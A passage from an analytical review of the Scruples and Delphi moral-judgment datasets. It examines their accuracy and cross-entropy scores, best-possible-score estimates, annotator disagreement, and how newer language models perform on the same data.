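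The comparison also doesn't test whether the model's outputs distinguish disagreement among voters from the model's own uncertainty. Cross-entropy uses only the expected share α₁/A, so the outputs (8, 2) and (0.8, 0.2) would get the same score on every pair. A proper test would take pairs with the same expected share and check whether votes are more often unanimous when the sum A is low than when it is high. The paper reports no such test. The training also doesn't guarantee that A will fall for unfamiliar actions, such as breaches of hospital rules, because the model learned to predict A from forum titles.

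Some evidence suggests that a model's ordinary probabilities are a poor guide to how much people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 long stories that split forum members roughly evenly, and tested whether models trained to judge single actions gave less confident predictions for these than for clear-cut stories. Given one story of each kind, the models gave the less confident prediction for the divisive one only 53% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, the models were trained only on clear-cut cases, so their training data contained no examples of divided votes.

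The Dirichlet-multinomial method needs several votes on the same pair for the model to learn how sure to be. With a single vote for action 1, the formula reduces to α₁/A, and the sum A has no separate effect. Delphi's comparison data contain only one label for each pair, combined from five votes, so Delphi could not have learned how sure to be from them.

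## What the accuracy scores show

The best model in the Scruples paper, RoBERTa trained with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, has a macro F1 of 0.783 on the test pairs of Dilemmas. The first and second actions in a pair are about equally likely to be the worse one, so macro F1 is close to accuracy, and the model picks the same action as most annotators on about 78% of pairs. Guessing gets 50%. A perfect score isn't achievable because five votes decide each majority label, and on a divided pair another five people might have chosen the other action.

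### Estimating the best possible score

Lourie and colleagues compare their models with an ideal predictor that knows what share of all potential annotators would choose each action, but not how the actual five voted. Its expected score, which they call BEST, is the best possible. Nobody knows the true shares, so they estimate BEST from the votes.

They treat the votes on each pair as random draws. If a share p of the population would pick action 1, the chance that k out of N annotators pick it is

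P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The researchers then assume that p varies from pair to pair according to a Dirichlet distribution. With two options, this is a curve from 0% to 100%, and two numbers, α₁ and α₂, set its shape. They choose the α values that make the votes in the whole dataset most probable. If most votes are lopsided, the curve has a peak at each end, and if most are close, it has a hump in the middle. This curve is called a prior because it describes what to expect of a pair before looking at its votes.

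Next, the researchers update the curve for each pair. If y₁ annotators chose action 1 and y₂ chose action 2, the new curve is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ + y₁ and α₂ + y₂. The researchers then draw a random share from each pair's curve and score these shares as if they were the ideal predictor's answers. They repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

The paper doesn't report the fitted values, but α₁ = α₂ = 1 is a convenient example. With these values, every share and every possible vote count are equally likely beforehand.

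| Vote | Chance that most of the population sides with the vote's majority | Ideal predictor's average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98% | 0.17 |
| 4–1 | 89% | 0.58 |
| 3–2 | 66% | 0.75 |

If these three results are equally common, the ideal predictor matches the majority label 84.4% of the time and has a cross-entropy of 0.500. The published estimates for the test pairs are almost the same, with a macro F1 of 0.846 and a cross-entropy of 0.498. Opinion in Dilemmas therefore seems to range fairly evenly from full agreement to an even split. In the example, nearly three quarters of the ideal predictor's misses are on three-to-two votes, because about a third of those votes go against the population's real majority.

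With hundreds of annotators per pair, the majority label would nearly always match the majority view in the population, so the best possible F1 would approach 1. But the best possible cross-entropy would stay near 0.5, because even someone who knows that opinion splits 80 to 20 can't tell which way a given person will vote.

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true shares. On data resembling Anecdotes, the estimates were within 0.6% of the ideal predictor's real score. The largest error, 3.1%, was for F1 with three annotators per example. The method assumes that annotators vote independently and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to the verdict. Those assumptions suit Dilemmas better than Anecdotes, where forum members can read earlier comments and choose which stories to vote on.

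### Why one person is a poor ceiling

Human performance, which researchers often use as the target for a model, is less suitable for Dilemmas than for questions with a right answer that a careful person will find. A Dilemmas annotator reports which action she finds worse, while the model has to predict which one most annotators chose. An annotator with strong views about family duty will disagree with many majority labels without making a mistake. She also gives one answer rather than a split such as 70 to 30, so researchers can't easily compute a cross-entropy for her.

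If opinion is spread as evenly as in the example above, a randomly chosen annotator would match the majority vote of five others about 71% of the time, and the majority vote of a new group of five would match it about 78% of the time. Lourie and colleagues report a human F1 of 0.804 on the test pairs. They mention collecting five extra votes per pair but don't explain how they computed the score. It is much closer to the group's 78% than to the individual's 71%, so they probably combined the extra votes.

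If so, RoBERTa is almost as accurate as a group of five people and more accurate than a typical individual. It was trained on labels from about 118,000 votes by the same pool of workers, and it predicts the pool's usual answer. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean it has better moral judgment than that individual.

A low rate of agreement with one person can also be due more to the item than to the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators on text-labeling tasks. In the studies where the annotators were more reliable, the models' average agreement with a person whose answers the researchers had held back was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other.

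### The results on pairs

The table shows how the main predictors in the Scruples paper did on the test pairs of Dilemmas.

| Predictor | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.505 | 0.693 |
| Style features, such as punctuation and sentence length | 0.524 | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression on words and two-word phrases | 0.643 | 0.660 |
| BERT | 0.720 | 0.606 |
| RoBERTa | 0.746 | 0.577 |
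| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| Human | 0.804 | – |
| Best possible | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The best model improves on guessing by 0.127 in cross-entropy, about 65% of the largest possible improvement of 0.195. On F1, which ignores how confident the predictions are, it achieves about 81% of the possible improvement. So the model is better at predicting the majority's choice than at estimating how large the majority is.

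Cross-entropy is easier to interpret when converted to the average probability (geometric mean) that a model assigns to people's votes. The best model averages 57%, compared with 50% for a program that always answers 50%, and the ideal predictor would average 61%. These numbers are close together because people disagree about so many of the pairs.

The test F1 of 0.783 probably overstates the model's performance slightly. The same model scored 0.760 on the validation pairs, while RoBERTa without the special loss fell from 0.757 on the validation pairs to 0.746 on the test pairs. With 2,360 test pairs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about one percentage point. The cross-entropy was steadier, at 0.570 and 0.566 on the two sets.

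### How far single words go

The logistic regression model, which uses only single words and two-word phrases, improves on guessing by about half as much as the best model in F1 and about a quarter as much in cross-entropy. Some of what looks like moral judgment in the scores can therefore come from vocabulary.

Style and length seem to reveal little about which action people judged worse. The model based on style barely beats guessing, and a rule that picks an action by its length scores 0.483, slightly worse than a coin toss. To see which verbs matter, Lourie and colleagues extracted the main verb of every action in the training pairs and compared how often each appeared in the worse action and in the better one. They then shuffled the labels at random 100,000 times to find out how large a difference chance would produce. Of 1,520 verbs, 23 passed this test. "Ruining" is about five times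 as frequent among the worse actions as among the better ones, and "lying" is almost three times as frequent. By contrast, annotators preferred the action containing "wanting" 57% of the time.

Most of these cues are either rare or weak. The four most common verbs on the list are "wanting", "telling", "being" and "asking", and none of them predicts the worse action correctly more than about 64% of the time. Together, the other 19 are the main verb in only about 9% of the actions. When one action's main verb is among the 23, someone who knew only that verb would guess correctly about 59% of the time.

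A model can legitimately use such a cue, because lying usually is worse than asking for something, and a person who had to judge from one word would rely on the same association. But some of the associations reflect the forum more than morality. "Visiting" is the main verb of the worse action in 64 of 86 cases and "inviting" in 159 of 234, presumably because, as with "helping", many of the titles are about *not* visiting or inviting someone. A model that has learned to treat "visiting" as a sign of the worse action will do well on more titles from the same forum but badly on a description of someone who visits a neighbor in the hospital.

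RoBERTa reads whole phrases, so it can do better than this, and the scores are evidence that it does. They can't show whether it has learned why an action is worse or only a larger set of more specific associations. A better test is to change a few words and check whether the answer changes when it should. *ProMoral-Bench* does this for single judgments, using 200 edited scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. One edit changes putting shampoo in someone's coffee to putting sugar in it, which should reverse the verdict, and half of the other edits should not change the verdict. With its three best prompts, GPT-4.1 lost only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on the edited versions, so it can't have relied much on isolated words. The Scruples paper reports no such test for RoBERTa.

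### Why full stories are harder

The same kind of RoBERTa model has a macro F1 of 0.302 on Anecdotes, where it reads a whole story and predicts who the forum thought was in the wrong. Humans score 0.490, and the best possible score is 0.707.

Part of the contrast with Dilemmas comes from the use of macro F1, which gives all five verdicts equal weight, even though "more information needed" makes up about 2% of the votes. A model that was perfect on the two common verdicts but never predicted the three rare ones would score at most 0.4.

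The cross-entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. The model scores 1.030, compared with 1.609 for treating all five verdicts as equally likely and 0.742 for the ideal predictor, so it closes 67% of the gap between them, slightly more than on Dilemmas. But treating the verdicts as equally likely is a weak baseline, because more than half of the votes blame the other party. Predicting the overall frequency of each verdict for every story would give a cross-entropy of about 1.13, and the model closes only about a quarter of the gap between that and the ideal predictor. The Scruples paper also lists 1.609 for this type of frequency baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the frequencies it publishes.

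Lourie and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is mostly in understanding complex narratives rather than in basic ethical judgment. The word-based models' results offer some support for this, since these models learn something useful on Dilemmas and almost nothing on Anecdotes. In Anecdotes, each character does several things and the author gives reasons for them, so the word "lying" is of little use without information about who lied.

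The forum votes also come from different people, and a model could rank actions well but still fail to predict which ones the forum considers wrong.

Understanding a story is also hard to separate from judging it morally. In the story about the towed car, a reader has to notice that the author had already warned the driver, and then make the moral judgment that the warning makes towing more acceptable. Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model a short list of each story's relevant facts. If its scores then rose to match its scores on Dilemmas, reading would have been the main obstacle.

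Newer models provide an indirect test because they follow long stories far better than RoBERTa does. *ProMoral-Bench* takes its Scruples questions from Anecdotes. The highest accuracy on these questions is 0.656, from Claude Sonnet 4, which saw five solved examples and reasoned briefly before answering. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reach between 0.59 and 0.60 at best. On the short, clear-cut scenarios of ETHICS, GPT-4.1 reaches 0.96.

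A program that always blamed the other party would match or beat Claude's accuracy of 0.656, as long as the benchmark's sample has a similar mix of verdicts to the Scruples test set. The Scruples paper reports a macro F1 of 0.161 for a baseline that always gives this verdict, the most common one, which implies that it is the majority label for about 67% of the test stories. Claude does more than repeat the common verdict, since its F1 weighted by class frequency is 0.680, and the constant answer would get about 0.54.

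So models that read better still haven't solved the task. However, they had at most five examples from which to learn the forum's conventions, such as when members say that nobody is to blame, whereas RoBERTa trained on 27,766 stories. Their low scores may reflect unfamiliarity with those conventions as much as poor judgment.

### Newer models on the pairs

Few outside researchers have reported Scruples results that can be compared with the original ones. The leaderboard on the dataset's web page lists only two entries, both by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, and the scores match the Anecdotes results in the paper.

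In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024), Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested four newer models on Dilemmas. For each pair of actions, they asked the model to answer "Yes" if the first was less ethical and "No" if the second was, then compared the model's probabilities for the two words with the annotators' votes. They also fine-tuned the three smaller models on the training pairs.

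| Model | Cross-entropy before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.669 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |

All of these scores are much worse than the 0.566 that RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached in 2020. Two of the fine-tuned models do worse than a program that always answers 50%. The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned Mistral as performing as well as GPT-4o, and the main text gives Mistral's score as 0.6699. But the table gives 0.6999, which matches the reported improvement of 1.26%, so the tie with GPT-4o appears to come from a misprint.

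These scores don't show that the newer models are worse at telling which action people object to, because a model can choose the same action as most people and still be penalized for overconfidence. In one pair, 80% of the annotators thought that being mad at a boyfriend for his lack of trust was less ethical than posting amateur work on a piano forum. GPT-4 gave this answer a probability of 99.8%. Its penalty for the pair is about 1.25, because it gave the answer chosen by the other 20% a probability of only 0.2%. The penalty would have been 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.50 for a prediction of 80%.

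Lourie and colleagues corrected every model for overconfidence before scoring it, but Senthilkumar and colleagues don't report doing so. The correction could have lowered any of these models' scores to about 0.693 or lower, since it can shrink every prediction toward 50%. The question format may also have hurt the smaller models. On the piano pair, all three gave "Yes" a probability of at least 75%, as they would if they generally tended to answer "Yes". Without accuracy or F1 figures, we can't separate the effects of these problems from poor moral prediction.

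Recent work also finds that choosing the majority's answer and estimating the majority's size are different skills. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger models agree with people's choices more often, but that their probabilities don't necessarily fit the human proportions any better. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared, across 120 experimental settings, two ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. Asking the model to state the percentages better predicted how annotators would divide, while asking it the same question many times and counting the answers better predicted the majority label.

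### Whether models match the spread of opinion

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) examined how models perform when people disagree. They collected newer stories from the Reddit forum that Scruples used, posted between July and December 2024. Because models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical wording, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized as forum posts. This left 1,618 stories, with an average of 32 votes each on whether the author's behavior was acceptable or unacceptable.

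Researchers asked ten models to judge each story as many times as people had voted on it, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The two differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender didn't reduce it.

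The models were close to people on stories where at least 90% of voters agreed. Where voters split nearly evenly, the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool. Some of this is sampling noise, because with 32 votes on each side, even a model that had the population's share exactly right would be off by about 10 points on such stories. A model that gave the same verdict every time would be off by about 50 points. The GPT models are closer to 50 than to 10, and they often repeated a single answer. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report in the paper's preprint that this answer was usually "acceptable".

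The method may exaggerate the gap because it relies on asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. In the comparison of 120 settings, that approach was worse at predicting disagreement. A chat model that gives the same verdict 32 times may still be able to predict that opinion is divided. Prompting also changed the models' behavior. Russo and colleagues reported that alignment improved by 64.3% when they added to each prompt moral values that people tend to mention for that topic, drawn at random in realistic proportions.

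The repeated verdict is the greater problem for a planner. A household robot that queries a chat model once will get a firm answer whether people are unanimous or evenly split, and the answer won't indicate that half the household might object.

### Picking out what matters

In Dilemmas, the forum member who wrote the title has already chosen which facts to mention. A robot has to pick out the relevant facts itself, such as that the person in the next room is on the phone.

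In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether prepared descriptions make language models look better than they are. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people read 12 short scenarios from published research. For each scenario, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs without being told who had written them, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to convert these choices into scores.

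No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. The best was GPT-4o, whose score corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with the lay response. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers had picked the best of four to six lay responses to each scenario.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons against lay people, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's model 47%. The other three were no longer distinguishable from lay people. The models kept up with people in giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so the weakness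 was mainly in finding the relevant features and, for two of the models, in weighting them.

The reversal is therefore real but partial, and its cause is uncertain. Unlike the old scenarios, the new ones contained irrelevant detail, used neutral wording and could not have appeared in any model's training data. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than lay people. Either they have no advantage on everyday problems like these, or they have one that the people who compared the responses couldn't recognize. The models were released in 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

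*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed an unrelated sentence before each moral scenario, joined to it by the word "Later". The scenarios included 500 actions from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that such distractors can shift models' judgments by more than 30% even when the right choice is fairly clear.

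Zhu and Lazar think the general picture is too gloomy, although Lazar also worked on the scenario experiments. They reanalyzed MoReBench, a dataset in which philosophers list the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' free-form answers cover roughly 60% to 75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such a list instead, three leading models covered 84% to 89%. Considerations that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

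The lists' high coverage of the philosophers' points is good evidence that models know which considerations can matter, but weaker evidence that they can select the ones that do. A long list will include most of the expected points even if the model can't tell which are important. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 54% in its free-form answers.

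### Accuracy and moral competence

A high score on Dilemmas shows that a model can predict how one pool of workers will usually vote, so anyone who wants to know their answers can use the model instead of paying to ask them.

Kilov and colleagues argue that predicting people's moral judgments is a different task from reasoning well about morality. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would be bad at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger. The comparison holds only if moral questions, like arithmetic questions, have correct answers that don't depend on what people think. Someone who denies this can still accept a weaker version of the argument. People sometimes give up a moral judgment once they learn more or notice that it conflicts with their other views, and a model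 trained on their first reactions will predict the judgment they gave up.

*Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes reflecting people's broad values from applying the correct moral principles to a case. A model's agreement with people's verdicts is also weak evidence that it shares their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the verdicts of people and language models and the moral grounds they chose for them, and found that models can agree with the majority while relying on different grounds. Two judges who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on another. For example, if one condemns reading a partner's messages because it invades privacy and the other because it causes distress, they may disagree about a case in which the partner never finds out.

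F1 counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes would do more harm than others if a planner relied on the predictions. Picking the wrong action does little harm when people split three to two, since two in five would have made the same choice, but it could do a great deal when everyone condemns that action. RoBERTa gets about 22% of the test pairs wrong. The ideal predictor would get about 15% wrong, mostly pairs on which people were closely divided. The Scruples paper doesn't report how many of RoBERTa's errors fall on pairs where the annotators all agreed.

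## How Delphi learned single judgments and comparisons

Delphi also learned from the Scruples comparisons, but they are a small part of its training data. The rest are single judgments such as "it's rude", so Delphi's results offer some evidence on whether learning many of these helps a model predict which of two actions people judge worse. Jiang and colleagues built the training data, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank, by converting five existing datasets to a common format.

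### Where the judgments come from

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the Norm Bank's examples. It contains 104,000 short situations from two Reddit forums ("Am I the Asshole?" and one for confessions), the advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of five-sentence stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations. Each rule combines a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am".

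The Norm Bank draws on ETHICS for short everyday scenarios with a clear verdict. By design, ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The Norm Bank also draws on Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts that people marked as offensive or harmless. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into an action, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", and included these actions to reduce racist and sexist outputs.

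For Moral Stories, crowdworkers started from a Social Chemistry norm and wrote a short story about someone with a goal. Each story has one action that achieves the goal within the norm and another that breaks the norm. These actions resemble a robot's options more closely than the Scruples pairs do, because the same person could take either one at the same moment. But the Norm Bank lists them separately, one labeled good and the other bad, so Delphi was never trained to compare them. Even as comparisons, they couldn't have taught it to choose between two wrongs, because one action is always acceptable.

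| Task | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Social Chemistry | 971,620 |
| Free-form | Moral Stories | 144,000 |
| Free-form | Social Bias Frames | 28,242 |
| Free-form | ETHICS | 20,948 |
| Free-form | All four | 1,164,810 |
| Yes/no | Social Chemistry | 477,514 |
| Relative | Scruples | 28,296 |
| All tasks | | 1,670,620 |

In the free-form task, Delphi reads a description of an action and outputs a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short verdict in words. "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the person. In the yes/no task, it reads a moral statement and outputs whether people in general agree with it, with a few words of explanation. In the relative task, which provides 1.7% of the examples, it compares two actions.

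Of the four sources of single judgments, only Social Chemistry has verdicts that people wrote in their own words. The other three have labels such as "good" or "offensive", which Jiang and colleagues put into words, often using a list of phrases they had prepared. Delphi's finer distinctions, such as between "rude" and "irresponsible", therefore come mostly from Social Chemistry's crowdworkers.

### How rewording multiplied the examples

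The Norm Bank has far more examples than its sources have judgments because templates turn each judgment into several examples. Under one Social Chemistry rule, it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The free-form task includes this action as a statement and as a question, "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" It also includes a version of each that adds the original situation, where someone is annoyed by a spontaneous change of plans. The correct answer to all four is "It's okay".

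Each action from Moral Stories appears in six versions: alone, with the situation, and with both the situation and the person's intention, each as a statement and as a question. Each scenario from ETHICS and each post from Social Bias Frames appears in two versions. Jiang and colleagues also varied verb forms, punctuation and capital letters so that Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike.

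For the yes/no task, a program reversed the judgment in each rule. The correct answer to "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is "Yes, it's ok", and the correct answer to the reversed version, "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", is "No, it's ok".

Dividing the size of each source by its number of versions gives about 243,000 judgments from Social Chemistry, 24,000 from Moral Stories, 14,000 from Social Bias Frames and 10,000 from ETHICS. The yes/no task seems to reuse mostly the same Social Chemistry rules, so the Norm Bank's 1.6 million single judgments are probably rewordings of about 290,000 separate ones. This is still more than ten times the number of Scruples pairs.

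The added versions prepare Delphi for different phrasings, but they contain little new moral information. They also don't directly show how circumstances change a verdict, because an action keeps its label when a template adds the situation to it. Delphi has to learn the effect of circumstances from differences between judgments, such as a rule about breaking a promise and another about breaking one in an emergency.

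Training on detailed examples seems to improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model on only the plainest descriptions, such as "ignoring", which make up about 7% of the data. They trained another on a random 1% that included detailed descriptions, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours". In the journal version of their paper, the model trained on plain descriptions was 87.1% accurate and the one trained on the mix was 89.7% accurate, although the first had about seven times as many examples.

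### The model and its training

Delphi is a fine-tuned version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. T5's input and output are both text, so it can learn different tasks without a separate output stage for each. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, a version of T5 already trained to answer questions from six datasets about everyday common sense. Moral judgments often depend on such knowledge. Understanding why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for instance, requires knowing that metal conducts electricity.

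Delphi is UNICORN fine-tuned on all three tasks at once. Training took 400,000 updates of 16 examples each, and four passes through the data took about 72 hours on Google's specialized chips. A marker at the start of each input shows whether it contains one action or a pair. The free-form and yes/no tasks share a marker because separate ones gave similar results, so Delphi has to distinguish actions from moral claims using the text itself.

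| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags | Positive; "It's fine" |
| Yes/no | It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Disagree; "No, it's ok" |
| Relative | Action 1: going to bed earlier than my roommate. Action 2: not being honest to my parents about university | 1 |

The commonsense training made little difference. A model trained directly from T5 classified 80.4% of free-form actions correctly, the same as Delphi. On comparisons, it was right 76.2% of the time and Delphi 77.8%, a gap that could be chance with 2,340 validation pairs. Model size mattered only slightly for single judgments. T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, classified 80.0% of the free-form actions correctly.

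### How well Delphi compares actions

Jiang and colleagues say that comparison is "not the intended use" of Delphi, and they report the relative mode only in an appendix. Most of the published evidence on Delphi's comparisons is one set of accuracy figures and a list of examples.

Delphi picks the more acceptable action rather than the worse one, but in a two-way choice this is the same task.

| Predictor | Accuracy on validation pairs |
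|---|---|
| Delphi | 77.8% |
| Delphi without the commonsense training | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 55.0% |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 54.8% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 52.6% |
| Always the more frequent answer | 51.8% |

Delphi also scored 77.8% on the test pairs. GPT-3 did little better than guessing, and solved examples didn't help it, although they helped a great deal with single judgments. GPT-3 may still have learned something useful about morality from its training text. BERT, a much smaller model that also started with only general text, reached about 72% after fine-tuning on the Scruples pairs. GPT-3 had at most 30 pairs to learn from, which may be too few because the pairs are noisy.

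Unlike the Scruples pairs, most of the 23 examples that Jiang and colleagues print for the relative mode compare two versions of one action, as a planner often would. Delphi ranks being late to class because of bad weather as more acceptable than being late because of a hangover, and firing people for lying about their education as more acceptable than firing them for being women. It also ranks stabbing someone *over* a cheeseburger as worse than stabbing someone *with* one.

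At least one answer looks wrong. Delphi ranks eating meat that expired a week ago as more acceptable than eating meat that expired three days ago. Most people would presumably say the reverse, if they considered it a moral question. The examples suggest that Delphi can respond to small changes in wording, but the researchers selected the examples and give no accuracy figure for such pairs.

### Whether the data set the limit

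Delphi has almost the same accuracy on the Scruples pairs as the much smaller models in the Scruples paper. On the test pairs, the best RoBERTa model of Lourie and colleagues has a macro F1 of 0.783 and the plain version has 0.746, and macro F1 is close to accuracy here. The largest RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters, around a thirtieth as many as Delphi, and Lourie and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics card.

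So neither the larger model nor the 1.6 million single judgments produced a clear gain. It makes some sense that the single judgments didn't help, because they rarely show how serious a wrong is. But the experiment can't separate their effect from the model's. To do that, researchers would have to train the same T5 model on the pairs alone and compare it with Delphi.

Disagreement among annotators explains a large part of the shared limit. Even Lourie and colleagues' ideal predictor would get about 15% of the pairs wrong, and Delphi gets 22% wrong, so a better model, however large, could remove at most about a third of Delphi's errors.

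That third might require more pairs rather than a larger model, since Delphi trained on only 23,596. Training on half of them and measuring how much accuracy falls would test this. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test only for single judgments, where the journal version reports 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data (fewer than 1,400 examples) and 93.2% with all of it. If comparisons followed the same pattern, doubling the number of pairs would improve accuracy only slightly. But comparisons may need more data, because five-vote majorities on close questions are much noisier labels, and a model needs more examples to learn from those.

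Delphi's training data may include single judgments about a few of the stories behind the test pairs, because Social Chemistry took some of its situations from the same Reddit forum. If so, Delphi's accuracy on unfamiliar actions is a little below 77.8%.

### What the 92.8% measures

Both Delphi papers report an accuracy of 92.8%, which does not include comparisons. Crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's written answers were plausible, with three workers rating each answer and the majority deciding. In samples of 1,000 answers per task, they accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers. The 92.8% figure is the average of these two rates.

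The journal version describes the 92.8% as the share of predictions that match crowdworkers' labels, but its methods section describes the plausibility ratings. The two measures can differ because a question can have several plausible answers. If the label for helping a friend is "it's good", a rater may well also accept "it's expected".

Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi's outputs with the labels automatically. The table shows these results for the validation set.

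| Measure | Delphi | Always the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Free-form, negative or not negative | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no, agree or disagree | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Delphi's accuracy on free-form actions rises from 80.4% to 93.5% when positive and discretionary count as one class. About two thirds of its classification errors are therefore mix-ups between actions that people approve of and actions they consider optional. Jiang and colleagues defend merging the two classes because the boundary is vague. For example, eating apples is good for you but has little moral merit. For a machine that only needs to avoid wrongdoing, the two-class figure is more relevant, though it still means a mistake on about one action in fifteen.

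The yes/no task is easier partly because some of the reversed statements are absurd. For example, the program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

A program that checked only whether Delphi's worded answers pointed in the same direction as the labels counted 94.6% of the free-form answers and 98.1% of the yes/no answers as correct, three to four points higher than human raters did. The raters seem to have rejected some answers that agreed with the dataset, so the dataset's original judgments would probably not have scored 100% from them either.

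The first Delphi paper compares Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, but the two scores measure different things. Delphi's score is the share of its worded answers that raters accepted. GPT-3 had no worded answers to rate in that test, and its score is the average of two automatic scores, 52.3% and 68.1%. The same average for Delphi is about 95.8%, and always giving the most frequent answer would get about 58%. With 30 solved examples, GPT-3 did produce worded answers, and raters accepted 82.8% of them, so Delphi's lead on the same measure is ten points rather than 33.

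None of these figures measures how well Delphi distinguishes minor wrongs from grave ones, since raters can accept "it's wrong" as plausible for both.

### Changing the circumstances

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi's judgments change with the circumstances. They wrote 259 situations by adding or changing details in simple actions. Delphi labeled mowing the lawn late at night "rude", but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere, and "rude" again when the neighbors are in town. GPT-3's judgment of mowing at night was also negative, but it stayed negative when the lawn was in the middle of nowhere.

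Delphi judged 88.7% of these situations correctly. GPT-3 reached 75.4% with three solved examples and 72.6% with 30. Jiang and colleagues report a 16.1-point lead for Delphi, which is its lead over the weaker GPT-3 result. Its lead over the better one is 13.3 points. Both leads are too large to be chance, even with only 259 situations. However, the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and the judgment in most of the printed ones depends on a single clear detail. Real circumstances often include several details that support different judgments.

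This test is also relevant to comparison, because if adding a detail changes the verdict from "okay" to "wrong", the two verdicts imply that the second version is worse. The journal version reports that Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and that both direction and size matched in 74.5% of cases. These results are compatible with 88.7% accuracy if most of Delphi's mistakes were shifts of the wrong size.

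A planner could therefore compare some actions without the relative mode, by getting Delphi's verdict on each. But this works only when the verdicts have a clear order. Delphi's verdict is "irresponsible" for skipping work to visit a museum and "wrong" for skipping work because you feel lazy. Both verdicts fall in the negative class, so the planner would need the relative mode to compare these actions, and that mode was right on fewer than 80% of pairs.

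### Newer models on the same data

The journal version adds single-judgment results for two newer models, both tested without solved examples. GPT-3.5 scored 79.4%, and GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that large-scale training and general alignment aren't enough on their own for a model to fully predict people's moral judgments.

The paper's results suggest another explanation for much of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, scored 82.8% with 30 examples, which is higher than GPT-4 scored with none. Examples teach a model the dataset's conventions, such as when to answer "it's okay" rather than "it's good", and Delphi was trained on well over a million. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 examples too. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score is now mainly of historical interest.

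More recent papers have used the Norm Bank for other purposes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) includes it and ETHICS among its datasets. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* reports the probabilities that four models give to "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong" for actions from the Norm Bank, before and after an unrelated sentence is added.

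| Model | Average probability of "It's wrong" | With an unrelated negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.3% | 83.3% |

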